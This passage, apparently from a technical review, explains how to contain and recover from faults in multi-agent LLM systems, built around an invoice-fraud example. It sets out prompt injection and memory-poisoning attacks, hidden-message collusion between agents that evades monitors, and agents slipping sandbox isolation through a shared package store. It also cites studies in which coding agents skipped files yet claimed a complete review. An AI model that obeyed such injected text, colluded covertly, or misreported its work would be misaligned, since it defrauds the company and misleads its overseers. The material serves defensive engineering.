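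Hostile agents can also coordinate in secret. Two other studies in the review, *Secret Collusion* and *CoMet*, show that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, in *CoMet* by using metaphors. For example, two reviewers might agree that "promptly" means "approve this one". A monitor would see two normal comments, and the company would count two independent approvals. Such coordination is hard to prove from the outcome alone, because reviewers that share a model or a source may agree without any secret channel.

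Persuasion is a greater threat than secret coordination to a group that relies on the Byzantine limit. The generals problem already assumes that traitors may conspire, so two colluding reviewers among seven are within the limit. Persuasion and selective truths can win over members that were sound at the start, and the limit does not restrict how many an attacker can convert. Yang and colleagues describe these studies only briefly, so their review shows that such attacks are possible but gives little idea of how often they would succeed against current models.

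The company could avoid much of this by having seven reviewers vote without seeing one another's opinions, and having a program pay an invoice only if at least five approve it. Two hostile reviewers then can't block an invoice that the five sound reviewers approve. They can get a false invoice paid only if three sound reviewers approve it by mistake, and they have no chance to persuade those reviewers.

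Voting in isolation also prevents reviewers from correcting one another, which can make their decisions less accurate. In Lee and colleagues' test with 500 mathematics problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 43% to 60% over six rounds in one network. The company could keep some of that benefit by recording one vote before the discussion and another after it. If the discussion turned a refusal into an approval, the invoice would go to a clerk.

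## How can a fault be confined to the agent where it starts?

A company can keep seven reviewers from persuading one another by having them vote separately. It can also isolate the agents across the whole invoice group, so that a fault in one has few ways to reach the others. Engineers build each channel of an aircraft computer as a fault containment region, with its own processor, power supply and clock, so a short circuit in one channel can't damage the next. A damaged channel can still send a wrong number, so they also add checks at the boundary that discard values that arrive late or out of range.

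Faults mostly spread between agents as messages. The misread €125,000 and the fraudster's account number both moved through permitted channels, so a containment region has to limit what an agent can pass on as well as what it can reach.

### What has to be separated

Agents in one company tend to share five kinds of resource, and a fault can cross through any of them.

| Shared resource | How a fault crosses | Separation in the invoice group |
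|---|---|---|
| Processes and networks | One agent's code reads another's files or contacts an outside server | A sandbox for each agent, with connections only to listed services |
| Contexts and memories | Hostile text stays in a context or store and affects later work | An empty context for each invoice, and supplier records that only staff can change |
| Credentials | An agent uses a password meant for another job | One login per agent, valid only for its own job |
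| Tools | One tool's description changes how an agent uses another | Only the tools that each agent's job requires |
| Budgets | Junk invoices use up everyone's model calls | A separate allowance for each stage and each sender |

Leaving out one kind of isolation can make the others ineffective. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package store, and about 1,200 of them used it to exchange messages.

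Designers follow the principle of *least privilege*, giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. The intake agent needs access to the invoice it is processing, but not to the company's other mail, the order database or the payment tool. The principle helps less with the payments agent, which needs authority to pay, because a fraudster only has to trick it into making the wrong payment. Security researchers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*.

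### Rebuilding the invoice group

In the original group, the intake agent reads a stranger's text and also supplies the account number for the payment. A safer design separates these jobs.

The new intake agent starts each invoice with an empty context and has no tools or memory. It can return only a form with five fields: a supplier chosen from the company's list, the invoice number, the order number, the currency, and the amount exactly as printed. The form has no field for a bank account or comments. A short program rejects any form with an unknown supplier or a missing field and parses the amount using the number format of the supplier's country.

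The records agent compares the form with the purchase order, using a login that can only read orders, and answers "match", "no match" or "unsure". The reviewer also sees the original page, so it can catch misreadings, and answers "approve", "refuse" or "ask a clerk". A conventional program then makes the payment. It takes the account number from a supplier register that only staff can change, and will not pay an invoice twice or pay more than the amount left on the order. Another conventional program replaces the orchestrator, since every invoice goes through the same steps.

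The forms and fixed answers are *typed messages*, whose fields accept only certain kinds of value. A choice among 400 suppliers carries less than nine bits of information, which is too little to hold an instruction. The invoice number needs more care because suppliers choose their own. Limiting that field to 20 letters and digits leaves far less room for an instruction than allowing 200 characters, which could hold a full sentence.

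A typed field can still contain a false value. Hostile text might lead the intake agent to report €9,000 for an invoice of €1,250, and the field would accept it because €9,000 is a valid amount. The reviewer may notice the error, but the firm limit on the payment is the balance left on the order.

### The hostile invoice again

The fraudster now sends the same invoice, with small print saying that the bank account is new and the records check is complete. The mailbox accepts it. The intake agent may treat the small print as true, but it has no field for passing it on. The records agent makes its own comparison without receiving the claim that the check is already complete.

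The small print reaches the reviewer on the original page and may persuade it to approve. But the reviewer can't choose the payee. If the order is open and the amount fits, the payment program sends the money to the real supplier's account on file. The payment is still a mistake if the supplier hasn't delivered anything, but the company knows whom to ask for a refund. The delayed version of the attack also fails, because no agent can save the new account number for next month.

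Honest suppliers that change banks now create extra work, because a clerk has to phone each one on a number already in the register before changing its account. The fraudster may try to deceive the clerk instead, and isolating the agents does not prevent that.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The new invoice group can follow a fixed program because its work hardly varies. An assistant that gets a different request every hour needs a new plan each time, and a model has to write it. If that model also reads text from strangers, that text can change the plan.

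*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that uses separate models for planning and reading. If an employee asks it to pay this morning's invoice from the paper supplier, one model plans the payment and another reads the invoice.

1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request, but not the e-mail, and writes a short program: find the e-mail, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and pay.
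2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires reading the e-mail, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and returns only the kind of value requested, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
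5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. If account numbers must come from the supplier register, a number from an e-mail can't go into a payment.

This defence works even if neither model recognises the attack. The privileged model never reads the small print, so the small print can't add a step to the plan. If the privileged model writes a bad plan that takes the account number from the e-mail, the check in step 5 stops the payment.

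On AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives a single agent everyday tasks and hostile data, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design handles some requests poorly, such as doing whatever a colleague's e-mail asks, because the plan then depends on text that the privileged model is not allowed to read. Someone also has to write the rules. The quarantined model can still misread the amount, and the labels would not reveal the error because they would still correctly record the invoice as the source.

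### What a security prompt achieves

Another method, which takes far fewer resources, is to add warnings to the agents' standing instructions. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems* (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026), a Google study, measured how well this works for a multi-agent coding assistant. It compared the assistant with and without about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) of security guidelines for every sub-agent.

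The failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60% across more than 150 single-message attacks, and from 75.00% (24 failures) to 46.88% (15 failures) across 32 multi-turn attacks. Attackers also needed more effort and more turns to succeed. The attacks that still worked tended to disguise a harmful request as part of the assistant's normal job, which Roshan and Nagesh call a "functional wrapper". For the invoice group, this might be a request to check a new supplier record by sending the supplier a small test payment.

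A few hundred words of warnings give a lot of protection for their length. But if each fraudulent invoice had an independent 2.6% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 27 would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, and invoices are easy to send. Warnings can make an agent less likely to misuse a tool, but they don't remove its access to the tool.

### Authority that shrinks as agents pass it on

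At the June 2026 meeting of IFIP Working Group 10.4, Victor Vargas presented a survey of this problem that included an example close to the invoice fraud. The example comes from *Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems*, by Vargas, Xu and colleagues. Sam, an employee, logs in securely and asks her assistant to summarise her e-mail and draft replies. Hidden instructions in an invoice from someone called Monica lead the assistant, three handoffs later, to start a bank transfer, which is logged as Sam's action.

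Sam's login worked correctly, but her full authority passed to the assistant and to every agent after it. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting an application act on a person's behalf at another service, dates from 2012 and covers a single handoff from a person to a service. Vargas and colleagues propose treating each agent as a *principal*, a party with its own identity and its own limited authority, instead of as an invisible extension of the user.

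The proposal has two parts. *Delegation identity* uses seven fields to record how authority passes from a user to an agent. A company with an agent in charge of payments could fill them in like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The finance manager |
| Agent | The payments agent |
| Scope | Pay invoice 4471 |
| Constraints | At most €1,250, to the account on file |
| Validity interval | Until 6 p.m. today |
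| Attenuation policy | The agent may pass on less authority, but never more |
| Revocation handle | A reference number with which the manager can cancel the grant |

Software can enforce the attenuation policy with a *macaroon*, one of the existing kinds of token that Vargas and colleagues mention. The issuer signs the original grant with a secret key k, using a function H that no one can run backwards:

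s₀ = H(k, grant)

To pass on less authority, the holder adds a restriction, such as "only invoice 4471", and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = H(s₀, restriction)

It then hands over the grant, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀. The next agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove this one because it can't recover s₀ from s₁. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the sequence and verify the token.

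Cancelling authority is harder, because an agent several handoffs away may not learn that the manager has withdrawn it. Short-lived tokens limit the delay. If tokens expire after ten minutes, the agent can act on withdrawn authority for at most ten minutes, but it needs 48 tokens in an eight-hour day. Vargas and colleagues found no benchmark that measures how long downstream agents keep acting after an agent's authority is cancelled, so how well real systems handle this is unknown.

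### Which agent is asking?

*Peer identity*, the other part of the proposal, is how agents recognise one another. Each agent has a unique identifier, a way to prove it, a record of where the agent came from, a set of credentials and, optionally, a trust score. Other agents then accept a message signed "records agent" only if the signature is valid. The system should also make false identities unprofitable. If one extra supplier agent would bring a fraudster €50 on average, registering it should cost more than €50.

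A system needs both limited permissions and verified identities. The payments agent could obey an impostor posing as the reviewer even if its token is limited, and it could misuse an unlimited login even if it verifies the real reviewer's signature. Vargas and colleagues note that hostile text can also change an agent's behaviour while its cryptographic identity stays intact. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents signed their messages to one another, which established who had sent them but not whether anyone had authorised the plan.

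Even a correctly identified agent with permission to act may do something the user never wanted. For example, Sam could ask her assistant to draft a reply, and the draft could give Monica the details of a private meeting. Vargas and colleagues therefore add a check of *intent* for consequential actions. The check can be made by a person, a fixed rule or another model, but not by the model that proposed the action. They point out that no general procedure can prove that a model has understood every natural-language request correctly. This limit matters less for invoices, because the company can write down most of what it wants.

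*Session 4 report* (Cinque and Li, 2026) records several objections from the discussion afterwards. Participants said that reputation is subjective and open to manipulation, so a trust score should be only one factor alongside cryptographic identity, provenance and credentials. In the invoice group, a fraudster could send twenty small, honest invoices to earn a good score before sending a false one. Others asked what happens if the system misreads the user's intent. A check would then compare the action with the wrong goal and could approve a mistake or block legitimate work. Participants also discussed who is liable when an agent causes harm, with a comparison to self-driving cars. Vargas agreed that these questions remain open.

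Another objection was that combining protocols never designed to work together could create new weaknesses. This matters for the proposal because Vargas and colleagues describe the gap as one of "composition, not invention". They scored fourteen mechanisms against eight required properties and found that most had three to five and none had all eight. Their own two-part model meets every requirement in a related comparison, but it describes a target rather than a working system. They have not yet published results for their prototype, PALADIN, which combines several layers of defence.

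Standards writers disagree about how much of agent authentication is new. According to Stride and Richer (2026), in *WIMSE Interim*, an editor of a draft on the subject told an Internet Engineering Task Force working group that AI is software, so engineers are not starting from scratch. But Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing tokens assume one organisation and few handoffs, and can't adequately limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly between companies. IBM Research's *When an agent acts on your behalf who holds the keys* describes combining existing identity software with a gateway that traces each action to both the code that ran it and the user who approved it. The invoice group has one owner, so such a combination may be enough.

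Verifying agents' identities also does less against accidents than against attacks. Vargas and colleagues trace every security failure in their survey to weak identity, delegation or trust between agents. But when the group of agents misread €1,250 as €125,000, every agent was genuine and did only what it had permission to do.

### Limits on tools and skills

An agent can also misuse a permitted tool by asking too much of it. The records agent might request every order since 1900 when it needs only one, which could slow the database for everyone. AEGIS (DSN 2026, industry track) limits such requests at a gateway, a program through which all the agents' MCP calls pass.

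Different tools use different names for the same quantity, such as "limit", "maxResults" or "count". *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) uses a language model to read the tools' descriptions before deployment, find the parameters that could exhaust resources, and translate them into common names. Staff can then write one rule for many tools. While the agents work, conventional software checks each call against the rule and rejects those over the limit.

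Priya and colleagues labelled 937 tools from 56 servers by hand and judged that 441 had a parameter open to this kind of abuse. The model missed 63 of those and wrongly flagged about 12 others. It translated 83% of the parameters exactly as the researchers had. Calls to a tool with no stored classification bypass the rules.

To choose a limit, they tested an image server under different loads and found that ten images was the largest request that kept errors below 0.1%. The 118 runs took about eight minutes each, so testing one parameter of one tool took nearly 16 hours. They then had 200 simulated users each request 1,000 images.

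| | Without AEGIS | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls | 4 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Median response time | 15.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

These results are hard to interpret because AEGIS is supposed to reject requests above its limit, and all 200 were far above it. The paper doesn't explain whether a "successful" call returned ten images or only a quick refusal. Either way, the server stayed available. AEGIS isn't designed to stop a flood of small requests. That would require a limit on each sender's total.

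Skills are harder to limit because an agent loads them in order to follow their instructions. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular job. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) tests a "guardian" agent that reads each skill first and gives the main agent a cleaned version. The guardian can clean skills as the agent loads them, which adds delay, or rewrite them all before the session begins. Its designers call it effective, but it is also a language model, so the author of a malicious skill could try to deceive it too.

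Restricting an agent's permissions can work without judging the text. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) studies skills that become harmful when their code is changed while an agent is running them. Barring agents from modifying that code was an effective defence, and harmless skills remained as useful as before. The DSN workshop programme also includes NinjaShell, a "skill-aware" defence by Alchaer, Ghanem and Bagchi against malicious skills.

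### Circuit breakers

Some faults will get past these limits, and a *circuit breaker* can then cut off the agent they come from. It is a small program that sits between two components and counts failures. It normally lets messages through, but after too many failures it opens and blocks them all. After a pause it lets a few test messages through, and it closes again only if they succeed.

Suppose a breaker after the intake agent opens when at least 5 of the last 20 forms fail the records check. If 2% of forms normally fail, independently of one another, about 1 in 26,000 groups of 20 would open the breaker by chance. If a software update raises the failure rate to 30%, any group of 20 has a 76% chance of opening it. Once the breaker opens, invoices wait for a clerk while someone investigates.

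A breaker can react only to detected failures. The original €125,000 would not have added to the count, because the records agent reported a match. A breaker is also a poor defence against a single large theft, because one fraudulent invoice is only one event. An attacker could use the breaker to stop payments by sending five bad invoices in a row. Counting failures separately for each sender would make that harder, though the company would still need an overall count to notice a fault in the intake agent.

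Other designs try to act sooner. Yang and colleagues describe several systems that look for suspicious agents by analysing the pattern of messages across a group, and one, SAIGuard, that predicts how a message would change the recipient and can block it before delivery. These systems might catch attacks that produce no error, but the invoice group would depend on the monitor's accuracy as well as the agents'.

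### Comparing the defences

Yang and colleagues propose a five-part "contract" for describing any defence: the attack path it should interrupt, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and what recovery is possible if it fails. The table applies these questions to the mechanisms above, and its last column shows what would be left to repair.

| Mechanism | Path it targets | What it observes | How it intervenes | What it trusts | Left to repair |
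|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | Instructions relayed between agents | One form at a time | Rejects a form before the next agent reads it | The checking program, and the absence of other channels | Effects of false values in valid fields |
| CaMeL | Outside text that changes a plan or a tool's inputs | The origin of each value | Blocks a tool call before it runs | The interpreter, labels and rules | Effects of permitted calls |
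| Scoped delegation | Authority used outside its purpose | Tokens and signatures | Refuses a call or cancels later ones | Keys, clocks and the issuer | Payments already made |
| AEGIS | Oversized tool requests | The parameters of each call | Rejects a call at the gateway | The gateway and stored classifications | Overload from unclassified tools |
| Security prompt | Hostile requests | The agent's own context | Makes refusal more likely | The model | Anything the agent had power to do |
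| Circuit breaker | Repeated failures | A count of detected failures | Cuts off a component after several failures | Whatever detects the failures | Everything that passed before it opened |

Of these defences, only the security prompt relies on the attacked model to protect itself, so it shouldn't be the only barrier before a payment. It is still useful within the other limits, for example to make the reviewer less likely to approve the fraudster's invoice.

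The contract also makes it easier to spot paths that are still open. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm. If the company introduced the intake form but left the old shared memory writable, the fraudster's account number could still reach the payments agent. A tester should therefore start from the payment tool and list everything that can influence the payee, amount and timing, instead of testing each defence separately.

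### What isolation can't separate

Agents work together because each has information that the others need, and a strict boundary removes some of it. If an invoice's second page deducts €200 for damaged boxes, the five-field form has no field for the deduction. The reviewer may notice, since it sees the original, but it can only refuse or call a clerk. The company could add a field for deductions, with an amount and a reason chosen from a list, but it will never foresee every case. A general "notes" field would let the fraudster's instructions through again.

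One compromise is to let the intake agent write notes that only a clerk can read. If 60 of 1,000 monthly invoices need a clerk for five minutes each, clerks spend five hours a month on them. This arrangement would work poorly for a team of research agents, because most of what they exchange is free text.

Separate sandboxes also don't stop agents from failing for the same reason. If the intake and review agents run on the same model, one misleading phrase may cause a fault on both sides of the boundary between them.

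The new design creates its own shared dependencies, because every payment now relies on the routing program, the payment program and the supplier register. Yang and colleagues note that central control can make a system easier to observe but increase the damage when the control fails. The two programs and the register are small and conventional, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test an agent. The register is the most attractive target, since one false entry would redirect every later payment to that supplier. The company could require two clerks to approve each change to a supplier's account without relying on an agent's summary of the supplier's request.

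## How can a system recover after a fault has spread?

The redesigned invoice group takes every account number from a register that only staff can change. Suppose the company is still running the original group, in which agents write to shared memory. On 3 March, the intake agent reads the fraudster's invoice and saves the false account number in the paper supplier's record. On 2 April, a genuine invoice for €1,250 arrives from the supplier, and the payments agent sends the money to the fraudster. On 10 April, the supplier phones to ask where its money is.

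The company now has to detect the error, find its source, quarantine whatever the error has reached, restore a good state, undo the effects outside the system and verify the repair, though not strictly in that order. Staff should ask the bank to recall the payment as soon as the supplier calls, even if nobody yet knows where the false number came from.

A simple model from Wang and colleagues illustrates how much recovery can matter. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never recover from errors, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If they make errors at the same rate but have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive.

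### Detecting the error

The false record went unnoticed for more than five weeks after the intake agent saved it, until an outsider spotted it. An automatic monitor might have caught it sooner. *LumiMAS*, by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, describes a monitor that logs each model call and tool use across a group of agents. One neural network examines measures such as running time and the amount of text processed, and another examines the meaning of what the agents write. Both learn from normal runs to compress a log and then reconstruct it. If they reconstruct a new log badly, the run is probably unusual. A third network combines the two analyses.

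Across five kinds of failure, the combined detector classified an average of 75% of runs correctly and wrongly flagged an average of 27% of normal ones. It took about 0.06 seconds per run, while the fastest language-model judges took more than 8. But it did much worse on poisoned memory, the failure most similar to the false supplier record.

| Detector | Correct on poisoned memory | Poisoned runs caught | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
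|---|---|---|---|
| Running time and similar measures | 52% | 80% | 75% |
| Meaning of the text | 72% | 71% | 28% |
| Both combined | 48% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80% | 89% | 30% |

Half the test runs contained a failure, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Running time is probably little help in detecting failures here because an agent can look up a false account number as quickly as a true one.

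False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where few runs are faulty. If the invoice group handles 1,000 invoices a month and nearly all are sound, the detector that examines meaning would flag about 280 sound ones. Solomon and colleagues also used an agent to classify the alarms, and it removed about 60% of the false ones on average. At that rate, clerks would still have more than 100 to check. A rule that flags every change to a supplier's bank account would probably produce far fewer alarms, but someone has to think of it in advance.

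Agents often fail to notice an error that has already occurred. Wang and colleagues cite CUA-Recovery, a benchmark that places agents in 2,250 desktop states containing an error. The agents noticed the error at most 44% of the time.

### Finding the source

If staff only correct the account number, the intake agent may save the wrong one again from the next hostile invoice. They also need to find out which agent introduced the error and when, which researchers call *failure attribution*.

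In 2025, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested methods for tracing failures to their source on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Wang and colleagues, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. That may be accurate enough to tell staff which agent to inspect, but not which of its actions to undo.

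Later methods that trace dependencies between events do better on Who&When than judges that read the log in order. Long runs are still difficult. In LongRCA, a 2026 benchmark where the cause lies a median of 48 steps before the end, the strongest method tested found the exact step 13.2% of the time. In TRAVERSE, a collection of 2,518 human-annotated runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

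Some of the labels are also doubtful. In 21 of the 25 Who&When runs where a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the script printed its own answer, the labels name a different agent as the cause, usually the web surfer. A method could therefore score well by repeating the mistake. Another study that Wang and colleagues cite found that simple predictors using surface clues could match GPT-4.1 on attribution benchmarks.

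The company can trace a fault to its source much more easily if it stores more information with each fact. Wang and colleagues propose storing a fact's source, version, time of observation and uncertainty in memory, along with the conclusions that depend on it. Staff could then look up the paper supplier's account number and see that the intake agent took it from an e-mail attachment on 3 March. Without that history, they might blame the payments agent, which only used the number in the record.

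### Why restarting the agent is not enough

Restarting the intake agent would clear the false number from its context but not from shared memory. Other agents could have used the number in several ways between 3 March and 10 April.

| What still carries the fault | Why a restart doesn't remove it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's record | It is in shared memory | Replace the number with one the supplier has confirmed |
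| A weekly summary stating that the bank details are confirmed | The orchestrator reads the summary, not the original record | Withdraw it and write a new one |
| A plan to pay the supplier another €3,400 on Friday | The plan already contains the account number | Cancel the plan and rebuild it |
| Permission to pay the account without further approval | The bank stores it | Cancel the permission at the bank |
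| A temporary agent that the orchestrator started to clear a backlog | It runs separately with a copy of the old context | Stop it and check its work |

Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the source and prevents further spread, from recovery, which also requires finding everything derived from the fault, revoking inherited authority, repairing the stored state and checking the result. They found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, especially when memories, delegated authority or newly started agents remain after the original attack. Researchers can measure spread by counting affected agents, but to study recovery they also have to define a good state and track the effects of the attack until the system reaches it.

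The company should quarantine every agent that can still write or act on the false number before it corrects the record. Otherwise the temporary agent might write the number back an hour later. Staff could stop that agent, hold all payments to the paper supplier and give the intake agent read-only access to memory. They should also keep a copy of the affected state as evidence. Freezing payments to every supplier would be safer but would delay hundreds of valid invoices, so it makes sense mainly if staff can't tell from the logs what else the hostile invoice changed.

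Quarantining one agent may come too late to contain a fault. In an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, hostile content in shared files spread to 60–80% of agents through as many as eight handoffs.

In another approach, each agent helps detect and isolate faults. Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, propose a framework modelled on the immune system. Each agent repeatedly monitors and analyses its situation, then plans and carries out a response, using a shared knowledge base. The framework checks for anomalies with a method inspired by dendritic cells, which help the body recognise threats. Agents also keep trust scores and pass information from neighbour to neighbour. They learn from one another's experience through federated learning, which improves a shared model without collecting the agents' raw data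 in one place.

Darabi and colleagues report that their multi-agent system has substantially better resilience and recovery than others. In the invoice group, neighbouring agents could warn each other and isolate the intake agent without relying on the orchestrator. But the shared knowledge base could also spread the false account number, and a hostile agent could spread false warnings. Isolating the intake agent would not recover the €1,250.

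### Restoring a good state

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state, and *rollback* means returning to one. If the company saves the invoice group's state every night, every checkpoint since 3 March contains the false account number. Rolling back to 2 March would remove it, but would also discard more than a month of correct work. The group would have no record of the payments the bank had already made in that period, and might pay more than a thousand invoices again.

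Rolling back one agent can also force others to roll back, a problem the computer scientist Brian Randell described in 1975 as the *domino effect*. Suppose the intake agent saves checkpoints at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40, and the records agent at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:30. They exchange messages every ten minutes, starting at 9:05. At 9:50, the intake agent finds an error and returns to its 9:40 checkpoint.

| Agent | Returns to | Message that the rollback undoes |
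|---|---|---|
| Intake | 9:40 | Sent to the records agent at 9:45 |
| Records | 9:30 | Sent to the intake agent at 9:35 |
| Intake | 9:20 | Sent to the records agent at 9:25 |
| Records | 9:10 | Sent to the intake agent at 9:15 |
| Intake | 9:00 | Sent to the records agent at 9:05 |
| Records | 9:00 | None |

The first rollback returns the intake agent to a point before it sent its 9:45 message, but the records agent has already received that message. The records agent must therefore return to a point before 9:45, which undoes the message it sent at 9:35. The intake agent must then roll back again, and this continues until both agents are back at the start. They lose 50 minutes of work because of an error that occurred in the last ten minutes.

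Engineers prevent this by coordinating the checkpoints, so that all components save a consistent state with no message half-delivered. They can also log messages and replay them after a rollback. Replay is less dependable with agents because a model may respond differently to the same message. The harness can avoid this by storing the model's outputs and replaying them, except for those that contain the error.

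*Forward recovery* corrects the current state and continues from there. This is usually the better choice for the false supplier record. Staff enter the confirmed account number, mark the old one as false and redo only the work that used it. REVISE, one of several recovery systems from 2026 that Wang and colleagues review, does this for agents' workflows by recomputing only the parts that a changed fact invalidates. It depends on a record of which results used which facts, so if nobody recorded that the weekly summary used the supplier's record, REVISE would leave the summary unchanged.

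Rollback is more useful when a fault is recent and confined to one agent. Even then, the agent may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that this would happen in 56 of their 95 failed runs. Randell's *recovery block* was designed for this problem in ordinary software. It saves the state, runs a program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the block restores the saved state and runs a different program. In the invoice group, a conventional parser could take over when the intake agent's amount fails a check.

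Intervening can also make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite work in which the same recovery step rescued some runs and disrupted others, and more runs succeeded when a separate component decided whether to intervene. In a payment system, that decision could depend on how much harm the error would cause. A false account number justifies interrupting twenty correct tasks, but a wrong total in a draft report may not.

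### Undoing the payment

Correcting the memory does not recover the €1,250 in the fraudster's account. Engineers handle such effects with a *compensating transaction*, an action that offsets an earlier one. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas*, which divide a long transaction into steps and give each step its own compensation. If the invoice group deducts €1,250 from the order's balance, marks the invoice as paid and sends the money, the company compensates for these steps in reverse order. It asks the bank to return the money, marks the invoice as unpaid and restores the balance.

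SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, applies this pattern to plans that several agents carry out. But compensation can fail, for example if the bank refuses the recall or the fraudster has already emptied the account. The company would then have to record a loss, report the fraud and still pay the real supplier.

The payment program may refuse the second payment as a duplicate because it has the same invoice number as the first. If staff turn off the duplicate check, a lost confirmation from the bank could lead the agent to pay the supplier twice. Instead, a clerk should authorise one replacement payment, and conventional software should give it a new key that stays the same on every retry.

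Wang and colleagues describe two 2026 benchmarks that show how often agents repeat actions. In 56–74% of LIMBO episodes, leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress or arrived twice. Adding a key to every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint creates the same danger, because the checkpoint may not include a payment the agent has already made. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues found five kinds of failure across five frameworks that use checkpoints and rollback. They demonstrated a double payment, unauthorised forwarding of e-mail and a bypass of a malware check. A checkpoint can also restore authority that should have ended, such as an approval the company has since cancelled.

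Several newer designs, mostly described in preprints, keep track of actions that a rollback can't reverse.

| Design | How it would handle a payment | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Holds the payment in an outbox until it has checked the task's combined effects | Good rules for the check |
| ACRFence | Logs the payment, so that a restored agent reuses the recorded result or starts a separate branch of work | Knowing which actions are irreversible |
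| Planarian | Records a compensating action and performs it during rollback | A compensation that exists and succeeds |
| Authority at commit time | Rejects a payment based on outdated information and makes the agent redo the work | A complete list of what the payment relied on |

Holding payments in an outbox is the safest of these approaches if the company can wait, because it can delete a payment it hasn't sent. But a day's delay would not have stopped the €1,250 payment, which would have looked normal until the supplier phoned eight days later. To catch such a payment, the outbox would need a rule that compares the payment's account with a confirmed one.

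### Verifying the repair

The company should decide what the repair must achieve before declaring it complete. Yang and colleagues ask anyone making a claim about a defence to state how the system verifies that it has restored the protected property. Here the property could be that every payment goes to an account the supplier has confirmed.

A program can search all memories, plans and queues for the false account number. The search would find exact copies but miss the summary stating that the bank details are confirmed, because the summary doesn't contain the number, so staff also need to follow the recorded dependencies. They could then run a genuine invoice from the paper supplier through a copy of the group that has a dummy payment tool, and see which account it chooses. They should also check payments to other suppliers since 3 March, in case the fraudster sent more than one invoice.

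An agent's report that it has cleaned everything is weak evidence that it has. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. A conventional program can at least record which files it opened.

The check also needs evidence from outside the affected system. In a study of AI monitors that approve payments, Luca Zanolini found that every reliable way to fool the monitors used a shared source of evidence. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For the supplier's record, a phone call to a number in the signed contract would provide an independent source.

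### Measuring how quickly a system recovers

*Availability* is the share of time during which a system is ready to deliver correct service. If MTBF is the mean working time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair, then

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

With a failure every 50 working hours and a two-hour repair, availability is 50/52, or 96.2%. Cutting the repair to 30 minutes raises it to 99.0%. To get the same improvement without faster repairs, the company would have to cut failures to a quarter as many, or one every 200 working hours.

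Faster repair helps much less if failures go unnoticed. If each failure stays hidden for ten hours before repair begins, cutting repair time from two hours to 30 minutes raises availability only from 80.6% to 82.6%. The company would gain more by detecting failures sooner. Availability also counts every hour of failure equally, whether the group is idle or paying a fraudster.

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts repair time to agents that keep running while their reasoning drifts from the task. It measures how long the group takes to return to coherent work. In the test, a simple group built with the LangGraph framework searched a collection of news articles. The software declared a fault when the best-matching article's similarity to the query fell below 0.6, or sometimes at random. It then chose one of four recovery methods.

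| Recovery method | Median time |
|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 4.5 seconds |
| Make a new plan | 5.9 seconds |
| Roll back | 7.0 seconds |
| Ask a person to approve | 12.2 seconds |

In Or's 200 runs, the median recovery took 6.21 seconds and the mean time between faults was 6.73 seconds. He describes the group as stable and puts the time it spends on correction at about 8% in one passage and 10% in another. But his own formula for availability gives 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21), which is about 52%, so the group would spend nearly half its time recovering. The 8% seems to come from another of his measures, 1 minus the ratio of recovery time to time between faults, which equals 0.077 here. That measure is a lower limit on the share of time the group works properly, not the share it spends on repairs.

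The recovery times were also simulated, so they don't show that rolling back real agents takes seven seconds or that a clerk can approve a payment in twelve. Or's study did not measure whether the agents' answers were correct after recovery, so a group that quickly settled on the false account number again could get a good score.

The formal definition of MTTR-A measures recovery time from the moment the system detects a fault. If staff finished repairing the supplier's record three hours after the phone call on 10 April, the recorded recovery time would be three hours, even though the false number had been in memory for 38 days. The company should report both figures, because the three hours depend on its repair procedure and the 38 days mostly on its monitoring.

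## How can resilience be tested and argued for before deployment?

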